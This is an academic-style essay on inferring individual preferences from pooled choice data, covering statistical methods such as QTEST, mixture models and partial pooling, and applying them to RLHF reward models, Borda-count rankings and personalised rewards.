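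A buyer's worst case is that the event does not happen, and a seller's is that it does. A trader who thinks the event has probability *q* therefore buys only if the price is below *θq*, and sells only if it is above *θq* + 1 − *θ*. With *θ* = 0.9 and a price of 50 cents, people buy if they put the probability above 56 percent and sell if they put it below 44 percent. Schneider assumes that beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, that wealth is unrelated to beliefs, and that everyone has logarithmic utility. At 50 cents, someone who puts the probability at 70 percent then wants to buy exactly as much as someone who puts it at 30 percent wants to sell. The market therefore clears at 50 cents, which is also the average belief.

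The bias cancels because beliefs are symmetrical, so it holds back buyers and sellers equally. If three quarters of traders instead put the probability at 20 percent and one quarter put it at 80 percent, the average belief is 35 percent. But with equal wealth and *θ* = 0.9, the market clears at 39 cents, because more of the people holding back are sellers. Schneider calls the result restrictive and says that biases do affect prices in general. Even in the symmetrical case, the bias keeps about 11 percent of traders out of the market when *θ* is 0.9, and nobody trades when it is 0.5. An accurate price is therefore poor evidence that the traders are unbiased.

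Biases that differ randomly between people do not always cancel. *Is Noise Trading Cancelled Out by Aggregation?* shows that independent biases still move prices if demand is not linear in the bias. Suppose an unbiased investor buys 10 shares, an optimist buys twice as many, and an equally biased pessimist buys half as many. The optimist and the pessimist buy 12.5 shares on average, not 10. In a model by Uppal and Bhamra, investors' biases cancel when added up but still distort asset prices and the wider economy.

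Who takes part also matters. *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (2023) reports experiments with betting markets, auctions and committees in which people could choose how strongly to participate. Giving people this choice greatly reduced some errors but left others unchanged or made them worse. Much of the difference came from confidence. Errors shrank in tasks where the people who performed better were also more confident, and so participated more strongly.

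### Sufficient conditions

Any of the following is enough to make some use of the population-as-individual heuristic safe, but they do not all justify the same conclusion.

- People are nearly identical in tastes and circumstances, and small differences between them have only small effects on what they choose. The total divided by the number of people then approximately describes each person.
- The property is linear in the individuals, as with purchases that depend on income along a straight line. The population's response is then the average response, and it is also each person's response if everyone has the same slope, as Gorman's condition requires.
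- The mix of people is stable, including their shares of income. Past totals can then predict future totals under similar conditions, even if they describe nobody.
- The question is only about the total, such as how many loaves a town bought last week. No assumption about individuals is necessary, though predicting next week's total still requires a stable mix.

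## Data and methods that recover individual preferences

To learn what individuals prefer, a researcher has to collect several choices from each person and keep each person's choices together. What the researcher can learn depends on whether the person faced different choices or the same choice repeatedly. Most studies collect too few of either kind to infer individual preferences without a statistical model.

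### What each design adds

The researcher learns only the marginal distributions if each person chooses once, but also learns the joint distribution if each person makes several different choices.

A few well-chosen questions can be enough to recover a person's preferences. *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* describes a test of attitudes to inequality that in theory needs only four choices, each between an equal split with another person and an unequal one. The chooser gets less than the other person in two of the unequal splits and more in the other two. Suppose half of a sample accepts an unequal split only when it leaves them behind, and half only when it puts them ahead. On every question, half the sample would accept the unequal split, as if everyone had chosen at random, but the individual records would show two opposite attitudes.

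Repeating the questions matters because a person's combination of answers can still contain mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman's money managers could have had different but fixed preferences, in which case nobody would have changed an answer if asked again. Or they could all have had the same preferences and made mistakes, in which case about 44 percent would have changed their answer to one problem and 35 percent to the other.

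Repeating the same choices can also show that someone's preferences change without being inconsistent. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tested people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing options. The experimenters offered all ten pairs of five items up to 15 times each and checked whether every participant's choice percentages satisfied the triangle inequality. The participants with this damage had unstable preferences, but their choices fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. A single round of choices could not have distinguished unstable preferences from cyclic ones.

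### QTEST

*QTest* (Regenwetter, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2014) introduced a general method, with software, for testing theories about choices between two options. The method lists the patterns of preference that a theory allows and works out what each one implies for a person's choice probabilities.

In *QTEST 2.1 Tutorial*, Zwilling, Regenwetter and colleagues (2017) illustrate it with a version of prospect theory and three gambles, A, C and D. A person has one choice probability for each of the three pairs, so these probabilities are a point in a cube. Each corner of the cube represents someone who always makes the same choice from each pair. The researcher enters each pattern the theory allows as a corner. The ranking D, A, C is the corner where the person always picks D over A, A over C, and D over C.

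The researcher then decides how far from the corner a person with that ranking may be. A majority bound requires the person to choose the preferred gamble in each pair at least half the time, so P(AC) ≥ 0.5, P(AD) ≤ 0.5 and P(CD) ≤ 0.5. A stricter bound requires the preferred choice at least 75% of the time, which changes these limits to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. A third kind of bound limits the sum of the three error rates, for example to 0.5, so a person who errs often on one pair must err rarely on the others.

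Finally, the researcher tests these inequalities against the person's choices, for instance with a Bayes factor. Suppose the researcher considers every point in the cube equally likely before seeing any choices. The Bayes factor for the inequalities relative to an unrestricted model is then the probability that the person's point lies in the allowed region, given the choices, divided by the region's share of the cube.

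| Predicted choices in each of the three pairs | Bayes factor, majority bound | Bayes factor, 75 percent bound |
|---|---|---|
| 18 out of 20 | 8.0 | 51 |
| 13 out of 20 | 5.9 | 0.14 |

The majority bound allows 1/8 of the cube, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 8. The 75 percent bound allows only 1/64 and gains much more support when the person chooses reliably. But if someone makes the predicted choice 13 times out of 20, their choices are moderate evidence for the ranking under the majority bound and moderate evidence against it under the 75 percent bound. Researchers should therefore choose the bound before they see the data, or report results for several bounds.

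If a theory allows several patterns, the researcher must also decide how to explain variation in a person's choices. The person may hold one pattern and make errors, in which case the allowed region is a separate box around each corner. Or the person may switch between patterns, which allows every average of the corners. Jim's adviser preferred whichever meeting place was closest to her classroom, and her choices fall within the averages of the transitive corners. If the researcher uses boxes with a majority bound instead, the same choices fall in the box around a cyclic preference. Researchers can use QTEST to test either account, but not to determine which one correctly explains her behaviour.

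The method works for any number of choices, but it becomes slow as the number grows. Regenwetter and Robinson's analysis of description and experience needed a twelve-dimensional cube, with a corner for each of the 4,096 patterns. Hertwig and Pleskac note that one Bayes factor is missing from the results because the calculation had already taken more than a month.

QTEST can also classify single participants. *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* compared each participant's choices with twelve patterns, six based on how demanding the options were and six on a liking for a particular task. To count as a participant's best fit, a pattern needed a Bayes factor above 3.12 and had to fit better than the next-best pattern by the same factor. The second requirement avoids classifying participants whose choices fit two patterns almost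 equally well.

### Sorting people into types

QTEST requires the researcher to specify the patterns in advance. A finite mixture model assumes that the population contains a small number of types and estimates from the data how each type chooses, how common it is, and how likely each person is to belong to it.

Suppose 1,000 people choose between A and B three times each. Half of them pick A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, but the researcher does not know this. On average, 365 people pick A every time, 135 twice, 135 once, and 365 never.

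The researcher starts with a rough guess, such as two equally common types that pick A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Someone from the first type would pick A three times with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and someone from the second with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. Someone who picked A all three times therefore has a 77 percent chance of belonging to the first type. After calculating this chance for everyone, the researcher estimates each type's probability of picking A again, weighting each person's choices by that person's chance of belonging to the type. The two probabilities move to about 0.71 and 0.29. Repeating both steps brings them to 0.9 and 0.1.

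This model needs at least three choices per person because it has three unknowns: the two probabilities and the share of people in the first type. With two choices per person, there are three possible counts of A, but their frequencies must add up to 100 percent, so only two are independent. A third choice per person adds the third independent frequency.

A model that divides people into types can fit the data perfectly even if those types do not exist. Suppose each person makes three choices, and people's probabilities of picking A are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A quarter of them would pick A three times, a quarter twice, a quarter once and a quarter never. Two equally common types, with probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.21, would produce the same result. With a fourth choice, 20 percent of the evenly spread population would pick A twice, compared with 16.7 percent of the two-type population,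 so a researcher would still need several hundred people to tell the populations apart.

So it helps to check whether the types predict anything else. *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* sorted participants into five groups, including people who learned mainly from their own results and people who learned mainly by watching someone else. The researchers checked whether each group's model could reproduce that group's behaviour, then repeated the check after randomly shuffling people between groups. If the sorting captures real differences, the models should do worse on the shuffled groups.

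### Partial pooling

Someone who picks A three times out of three has a personal share of 100 percent, but few researchers would conclude that this person will never pick B. Partial pooling estimates a person's preference from both their own choices and the population's. A hierarchical model does this by estimating the distribution of preferences in the population and each person's preference at the same time. In a Bayesian version, the population distribution is the starting estimate for each person, and that person's choices update it.

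Suppose people's probabilities of picking A follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution, a single-humped curve between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.6. Its height at *p* is proportional to *p*⁵(1 − *p*)³. Someone who picks A with probability *p* will pick it in all three of three choices with probability *p*³. Multiplying the two gives *p*⁸(1 − *p*)³, the shape of a Beta(9, 4) distribution. Its average is 9/13, so the estimate for a person who picked A all three times is about 0.69.

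In effect, the population counts as ten earlier choices, six of A and four of B. After *n* choices, including *k* of A, the estimate is

(6 + *k*)/(10 + *n*)

The person's own share therefore has a weight of *n*/(*n* + 10), which is 3/13 after three choices. Thirty As in a row would raise the estimate to 0.9. The model uses the whole sample to estimate how many earlier choices the population should count for. In a population with the same average but much larger differences between people, such as Beta(0.6, 0.4), the population counts as only one choice, and three As give an estimate of 3.6/4, or 0.9. Mixed logits also use a population distribution of tastes, and developers can use partial pooling when they personalise reward models.

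Hierarchical models can also check a conclusion drawn from pooled data. People are more likely to call an argument valid if they believe its conclusion. An earlier analysis of pooled data found that believable conclusions make people readier to accept any argument but do not affect how well they distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a hierarchical model that allowed for differences between people, problems and studies. The finding held for the sample overall, but there were signs that the effect of belief depended on reasoning ability. Believable conclusions may therefore affect how well some people distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones, even though the average effect is near zero.

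The main risk is assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of preferences in the population. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, warn that hierarchical estimates depend on the population model and cluster towards the population's centre, especially when each person supplies few data. Suppose a tenth of people always pick A and everyone else picks it 5/9 of the time, for an average of 0.6. Someone who picks A ten times out of ten almost certainly belongs to the tenth who always do, and the probability that they pick A next time is 99 percent. A model that assumes a Beta distribution with the same average and spread gives 78 percent. The researcher could miss a minority with unusual preferences because the model has moved their estimates towards everyone else's.

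### Does individual detail improve prediction?

In a comment on a paper by Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, Erev and Feigin contrast two ways of predicting choices. An individual-first approach estimates each person's preferences separately and combines the estimates to describe the population. A distribution-first approach estimates how preferences are distributed in the population and uses that distribution to predict individuals. According to the reply by Regenwetter and colleagues, Erev and Feigin suggest that distribution-first approaches do better in prediction tournaments.

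The Beta(6, 4) population shows how this can happen. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of three estimates of a person's probability of picking A. (It is the square root of the average squared error.)

| Choices observed | Person's own share | Population average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 15 | 4.5 |

After three choices, a researcher who uses only the person's own data does worse than one who uses only the population average. Partial pooling does better than either throughout, although here the researcher knows the true distribution of preferences in the population.

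Hertwig and Pleskac warn of overfitting, in which a model flexible enough to capture every fluctuation in a person's choices also captures noise, and then predicts the person's next choices badly. They acknowledge that Regenwetter and Robinson's Bayesian method penalises complex models, but say that no such penalty is fail-safe and ask for tests on new behaviour under new conditions. Scheibehenne similarly argues that accounting for all individual differences risks overfitting.

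Regenwetter and colleagues reply that overfitting means fitting noise, and that real differences between people are not noise. A model that lists all six faces of a die, instead of predicting 3.5, does not overfit. A model that predicts that drivers keep left in some countries and right in others does not overfit either, even though the average position is the middle of the road.

This is a good reason not to replace a population with its average, but it does not address the warning about small samples. The faces of a die are known in advance, whereas a researcher with three choices from each person has to work out which differences are real, and will often be wrong if they treat them all as real. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher can model the full range of preferences and still use data from the population to make each person's estimate less noisy.

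Erev and Feigin also discuss how many parameters a model can have for each person. Regenwetter and colleagues answer that a model with far more parameters than data can still be very restrictive. QTEST supports this. Each pair of gambles has its own choice probability, yet the 75 percent bound for one ranking of three gambles excludes 63/64 of the possibilities.

The winner of a tournament may also depend on how predictions are scored. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a car safety device with 100 features. Two features fail, each for a different 0.5 percent of drivers, sending some the wrong way on a motorway and others onto crowded pavements. About 9,999 of every 10,000 predictions about the device are correct, but it would kill scores of people. Counting correct predictions can also favour a theory that every individual violates. A tournament is therefore a fair test of forecasts on similar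 problems, but weaker evidence about how individuals choose.

### When group fits are better

The same trade-off affects the choice between theories. Smith and Little describe a 2008 study in which Cohen, Sanborn and Shiffrin fitted models of forgetting, categorisation and information integration to both group and individual data. When each participant had completed only a few trials, the group data often gave more accurate results, because averaging reduces noise. Smith and Little conclude that researchers have to check for distortion case by case.

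*Stochastic attractor models of visual working memory* describes an attempt to identify which of three models had produced a set of memory errors. The researchers could identify two of the models from one subject's data, but recognised the third, which includes a bias towards certain responses, in only six of ten subjects. Better starting values for the fit did not help, because a single subject's data contained too much noise. With the group's data, they could identify all three models reliably.

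Group fits are still risky when people follow different kinds of process. Averaging the sudden learners' records would reduce the noise, but it would also produce a smooth curve that favours the wrong theory. A group fit is safest when separate evidence, perhaps from testing a few people at length, shows that everyone follows the same kind of process.

### How reliable are individual scores?

Some researchers score people on how rational their choices are and look for links with age, income or brain activity. This works only if the scores distinguish one person from another. The usual measure of reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. In the Beta(6, 4) population, a person's share of As over *n* choices has a reliability of *n*/(*n* + 10), which is also the weight that partial pooling gives to the person's own data. It takes 30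 choices to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined two common scores. One estimates how much money a person wastes through inconsistent choices, and the other is the size of the person's largest set of choices that are consistent with one another. In their main replication, 148 people repeatedly divided money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. They completed three 40-decision versions of the task, then repeated all three. Reliability between the two rounds was 0.43 to 0.52 for the first score and 0.34 to 0.64 for the second. In five published data sets on other kinds of choice, reliability ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

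Reliability did not improve when Nitsch and colleagues let people revise some of their choices, so mistakes do not seem to be the main reason it was low. Most participants were highly consistent, which left little difference between them to measure. The population's average score predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as that person's own earlier score did.

Longer tests may not improve reliability much. If errors were independent, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.52 would raise its reliability to about 0.68. But when Nitsch and colleagues combined 80 decisions and compared them with another 80 from the same people about five months later, the reliability of the first score was still 0.51. Real changes over those months could have cancelled the gain. Fatigue is another limit. The number of participants who felt very tired rose from 10 after the first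 round to 29 after the second. These results don't apply to every trait. Nitsch and colleagues note that measures of how people discount delayed rewards seem reliable.

### A few people, measured intensively

Smith and Little recommend that researchers who study individual processes test a few people for a long time. Each participant is then a replication, so a consistent result in six people amounts to six experiments. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and experiments on vision often report data from two or three people. Smith and Little accept that famous successes don't prove that the method usually works, but they see no sign that vision research has more trouble with replication than fields that use large samples.

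Vision researchers also reduce the differences between participants by using practised observers and adjusting the stimuli to each one's sensitivity. For example, they may set an image's contrast at a multiple of the faintest contrast that person can detect. An experimenter who studies preferences can similarly adjust the prizes so that each participant finds the choices equally hard, but training them to have similar tastes would destroy what the experiment is supposed to measure.

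Intensive testing can expose patterns that exist only in pooled data. Smith and Little cite work by Liew and colleagues on three effects in which the other available options influence a choice. All three effects appeared in the pooled data, but no participant showed them all.

Repeated testing works best when one trial has little influence on the next. People may remember an earlier choice between two snacks and repeat it, or get tired of the snack they keep choosing. They are less likely to remember one faint pattern among thousands. Birnbaum found that people's choices between gambles drifted over repeated trials, which suggests that earlier choices can affect later ones in research on preferences.

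Testing only a handful of people also reveals little about how common a preference is. If all five people in a study prefer A, the share of the population that prefers A could still be as low as 55 percent, since five people drawn at random from such a population would all prefer A about 5 percent of the time. One solution is to test a few people at length to learn how much individuals waver and whether their preferences drift, then ask a large sample a few questions, each at least twice, to estimate how preferences are distributed.

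## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Companies that build AI chatbots also infer preferences from choices. A language model that has only learned to predict text often gives unhelpful or harmful answers, so companies train it further on people's comparisons of its responses. The companies usually pool these comparisons and fit one set of preferences to the whole group.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

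The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. The language model generates two responses to the same prompt.
2. A person, called an annotator, picks the better response.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, its reward.
4. They adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards, while keeping it close to the original.

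The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(AB) = *e*^(*r*(A)) / (*e*^(*r*(A)) + *e*^(*r*(B)))

This is the logit formula for two options, with rewards in place of utilities. A response whose reward is 1 higher than the other's is chosen in 73 percent of comparisons, and one whose reward is 2.2 higher is chosen in 90 percent. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

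The reward model assigns each response one reward, regardless of who is choosing. If 60 percent of annotators pick A over B, the fitted model describes one person who leans towards A, and treats the 40 percent of choices for B as that person's random variation. The formula therefore builds in the population-as-individual heuristic. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imagined chooser a "mythical user". They show that in their setting the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

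One set of rewards can reproduce the pooled shares exactly only if the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. When people's tastes differ, the shares often break this rule, even if each person follows it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then finds the rewards whose predicted shares come closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that annotators compare more often.

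### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the data are unlimited. An option's Borda count is the share of choices it wins against each other option, averaged over those options. The name comes from a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

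Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses ABC, 40 percent rank them BCA, and all of them always pick the response they prefer.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B wins an average of 70 percent of its comparisons, A wins 60 percent and C wins 20 percent. B therefore gets the highest reward, although A would beat either rival in a majority vote. If C's reward is 0, the best-fitting rewards are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model predicts that most people prefer B to A, but most people chose A over B.

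This happens because the fit can be improved until each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. At the best fit, for every option *a*,

Σ P(*ab*) predicted by the model = Σ P(*ab*) in the data

where both sums run over the other options *b*. An option's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the option with the most actual wins must have the highest reward. In the table, B's predicted shares against A and C are 58 and 82 percent, which add up to the same total as its actual shares of 40 and 100 percent.

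Whether training the chatbot to prefer B is a mistake depends on how strongly people prefer some responses to others. If everyone values their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and their last choice at 0, the average value is 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A. But if the people who rank the responses ABC think B is hardly better than C, B's average falls to just over 0.4 and A is better. The comparisons are the same in both cases because they record only which response each person prefers, not by how much.

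Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users each lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant and 20 percent each gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 points but loses 80 percent of comparisons, so training would discourage it.

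Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The grant violates the same-distribution requirement because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about ordinary advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

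Developers can also change the winner without changing anyone's preferences. If they left out C, A would get a higher reward than B. If they kept C but asked annotators to compare A with B more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, A would also come first. The Borda result assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, so with real data the ranking depends partly on how developers chose the pairs.

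Annotators who understand this may have a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who rank the responses ABC answered as though they preferred C to B, A would win an average of 60 percent of its comparisons, C 50 percent and B 40 percent, so they would get their favourite. A single annotator in a large dataset has little influence, so this is mainly a risk when many annotators coordinate or share the same motive.

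### Identical comparisons from different populations

Suppose half the annotators rank three responses ABC and the other half rank them CBA. Every comparison then splits 50/50. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common, or if nobody has a stable preference and everyone tosses a coin. In each case, the reward model gives the three responses equal rewards.

| Population | Pick A over B | Pick B over C, among those who picked A over B | Change their answer when asked the same question again |
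|---|---|---|---|
| Half ABC, half CBA | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| All six rankings equally common | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A developer would want to treat these populations differently. If half rank the responses ABC and half CBA, a chatbot could satisfy everyone by giving A to some people and C to others. If it had to give everyone the same response, it could choose B, which is nobody's favourite but also nobody's last choice. If all six rankings are equally common, offering only A and C would leave a third of people without their favourite, and B would be as likely as A or C to be someone's last choice. People who choose by coin toss may not need different responses.

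The pooled comparisons contain only the first column of the table. Asking each annotator the same question twice would identify the coin-tossers, but distinguishing the two populations with fixed rankings requires answers from the same annotator about different pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a related proof that a broad class of statistical methods cannot estimate how much rewards vary between annotators unless the data include annotators' identities.

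### What labelled comparisons add

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study what developers can learn about a single pair of responses. Besides opposite preferences and wavering, they consider that a 50/50 split may occur because annotators think the responses are equally good but have to pick one. Letting annotators decline to choose shows how many have no preference.

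Saravanan and colleagues measure stable disagreement by comparing how often two annotators give different answers to a question with how often one annotator does when asked it twice. If 30 percent of annotators always pick A, 10 percent always pick B and 60 percent toss a coin, two annotators will differ 48 percent of the time and one annotator's two answers will differ 30 percent of the time. The 18-point gap is due entirely to stable differences between people.

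Saravanan and colleagues also simulated a developer deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the responses or ask for more information. With only anonymous forced choices, the developer did little better than guessing. The developer could reliably identify the right action in all three cases only when the data included repeated questions and annotators had the option to decline. The simulated annotators behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the simulation tests the mathematics but not how well the method works with real people. The researchers suggest collecting repeats for a small part of a dataset, which would be much cheaper than repeating every question.

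Asking people the same question repeatedly can also reveal how strongly they feel, if choices become more reliable as the difference in utility grows. Suppose everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. For 70 percent of people, A is better than B by 1, so they pick it 73 percent of the time. For the other 30 percent, B is better by 4, so they pick A only 2 percent of the time. A gets 52 percent of the pooled choices, but B's average utility is higher by 0.5. With many answers from each person, the developer could estimate how often that person picks A and work back to the difference in utility.

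Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeated comparisons a developer needs to rank AI models by average utility. A simple method estimates each person's utilities and averages them. Because its estimates are biased when there are few repeats, it needs about four times as many repeats per person and task when the smallest gap between two models halves. Better methods need only a fixed number of additional repeats each time the gap halves.

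This is encouraging, but it assumes that repeated answers are independent and that developers already know how reliably choices follow utility. Someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it would seem to have a stronger preference than they do. Existing data also contain few repeated answers. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare responses from two AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each. Each user's votes usually covered different prompts, since users write their own.

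### How much pooling can cost

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure how much average utility is lost by learning from comparisons. They divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A policy is a rule for how likely the language model is to give each response. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the average utility they could have had.

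They assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a number *β*. The higher *β* is, the more reliably people choose the response they prefer. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) · (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*))

With *β* = 1, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the best 73 percent of the time, and the limit is 1.08. With *β* = 5, they pick the best more than 99 percent of the time, but the limit rises to 2.53, so in the worst case people get only about 39 percent of the achievable average utility. More reliable choices make the problem worse because people with weak and strong preferences start to choose the same way, so the shares contain less information about how much anyone cares.

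RLHF's worst case is at least about twice this limit when *β* is large. It can be much worse when developers also keep the new policy close to the original model, as they normally do. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the limit. It looks for the policy whose responses do best against the strongest competing policy, instead of adding up each response's wins. In the example with rankings ABC and BCA, it would choose A, which beats both rivals. In a Condorcet cycle, where each option loses to another, it would choose among the options at random.

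These results describe the worst population a developer could face, and real populations may be much easier to serve. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tried to reduce distortion by learning one policy whose responses can depend on which groups a user belongs to. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, they simulated one comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure utility. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, which means it got about 78 percent of the utility that the best single policy for that group would have provided. The new method reduced the distortion to 1.08, which raised that share to about 93 percent.

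This experiment used real tastes but not real comparisons, and four coffees are much simpler than the possible responses of a chatbot. Brodkey and colleagues also report lower distortion in a second experiment with six answers to a question. A language model generated the ratings, so that experiment tests whether the method works on another set of numbers more than whether it suits people.

### What annotators disagree about

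Before RLHF became common, researchers already had to decide what to do when annotators disagreed about labels, such as whether a comment was toxic. They usually kept the majority label and treated the others as errors. Researchers who objected to this often tried to explain the disagreement by annotators' demographics.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested that explanation in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). They trained models to predict how individual annotators would label toxic comments. Adding components for groups based on characteristics such as age and gender did not significantly improve the predictions. As with Robinson's areas and their residents, average differences between groups can be real without helping much to predict what a particular annotator will do. In a 2025 follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and another team found that language models predicted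 labels better after training with demographic details, but most of the gain came from learning how particular annotators behaved rather than from patterns shared by a demographic group.

Developers who personalise a chatbot by demographic group could therefore serve many individuals badly. To check whether they do, they need data that link each judgement to the person who made it. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, does this for 1,500 people from 75 countries and also records their backgrounds and stated preferences.

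Some apparent disagreement may come from forcing people to choose one response when they would accept several. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants in Malaysia to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79 percent of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. For example, the answer to when Malaysia became independent could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

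Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most accepted response discards answers that are valid from different cultural or historical perspectives. Participants' written explanations support this for some prompts, but the 79 percent figure does not. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If each judgement were independent and had a 65 percent chance of being "acceptable", about 80 percent of prompts would have at least two responses with majority support. The 79 percent figure therefore shows that people accepted many responses, not that they had different reasons for accepting them.

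The study also did not train a reward model. A reward model scores every response, so it could give high rewards to both 1957 and 1963. The loss occurs if developers then train the chatbot so hard to maximize reward that it almost always gives the same answer.

### Personalised and distributional rewards

The most direct remedy is to estimate a separate reward for each person. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this when each person has made only a few comparisons. The method uses everyone's choices to learn which features of a response matter, such as length or formality, and each person's own choices to learn how much weight that person gives each feature. The paper also proposes dividing people into clusters and learning one reward model per cluster. Both approaches use other people's choices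 to estimate a person's reward, as partial pooling does, and both can go wrong if someone cares about a feature that hardly anyone else does.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compares one pooled reward model with separate models for three estimated clusters. The data were 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, divided equally into groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. The pooled model predicted 46.9 percent of choices correctly, and the cluster models predicted 67.9 percent. The difference between the best- and worst-served groups was 15.9 percentage points with the pooled model and 9.6 with the cluster models.

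The pooled model's 46.9 percent accuracy is not clearly worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing, given that only about a quarter of the comparisons were set aside for testing. The model probably learned almost nothing useful because the groups' preferences cancelled out. Gopinadh and colleagues describe the result as a majority overriding minorities, but their experiment can't show this because the groups were the same size, at 20 raters each. It does show that separating opposed preferences can help when they exist, but not how often real annotators are so sharply divided, since the researchers built those preferences into the raters.

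*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues more broadly for personalisation but reports no new experiment. It cites improvements of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a set of tests in which language models use a person's past writing or choices to complete a new task for that person. These improvements show that individual histories contain useful information, but they are less direct evidence about RLHF, because matching what someone wrote or chose before is different from producing the response they would prefer.

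Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping one reward model but having it estimate a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean reward *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / √(*σ*(A)² + *σ*(B)²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*. A large spread is a warning that people may disagree about the response, or that they judged it by different standards.

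They tested this on a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Models trained on only one kind of comparison attributed 77 to 89 percent of the variation in rewards to the responses themselves. When the researchers combined the data without recording which standard applied, the figure fell to 53 percent, which showed that the method had detected missing information.

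A distributional reward model also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. The distributional model did so for only 13 percent when it scored each response by the low end of its estimated rewards. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The improvement came from this cautious scoring, since the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one when it used average rewards.

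A distributional model trained on pooled comparisons still can't recover information that pooling has removed. If every comparison splits 50/50, equal means fit the data perfectly whatever the spreads are, so the model can't distinguish the population that is split between ABC and CBA from the one with all six rankings. It is better suited to flagging responses for developers to investigate than to measuring how people's preferences differ.

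### When everyone shares one system

Advocates of a single reward model can reply that developers have to release one system, and that someone must decide how it behaves when people disagree. Gârbacea considers a version of this objection, that regulators would find it harder to audit a system or hold its developers to account if its behaviour differed for every user. She answers that developers can personalise only some behaviour. She would let users determine tone, length and technical detail, add safeguards for sensitive or value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protections for other people the same for everyone.

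One system can also give different people different responses. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half of users value only one response and the other half value only another. Any policy that ignores which type a user is achieves half the possible average utility, but a single policy that takes it into account can satisfy everyone. The need for one system is therefore a poor reason to ignore individual preferences about choices such as how long an explanation should be.

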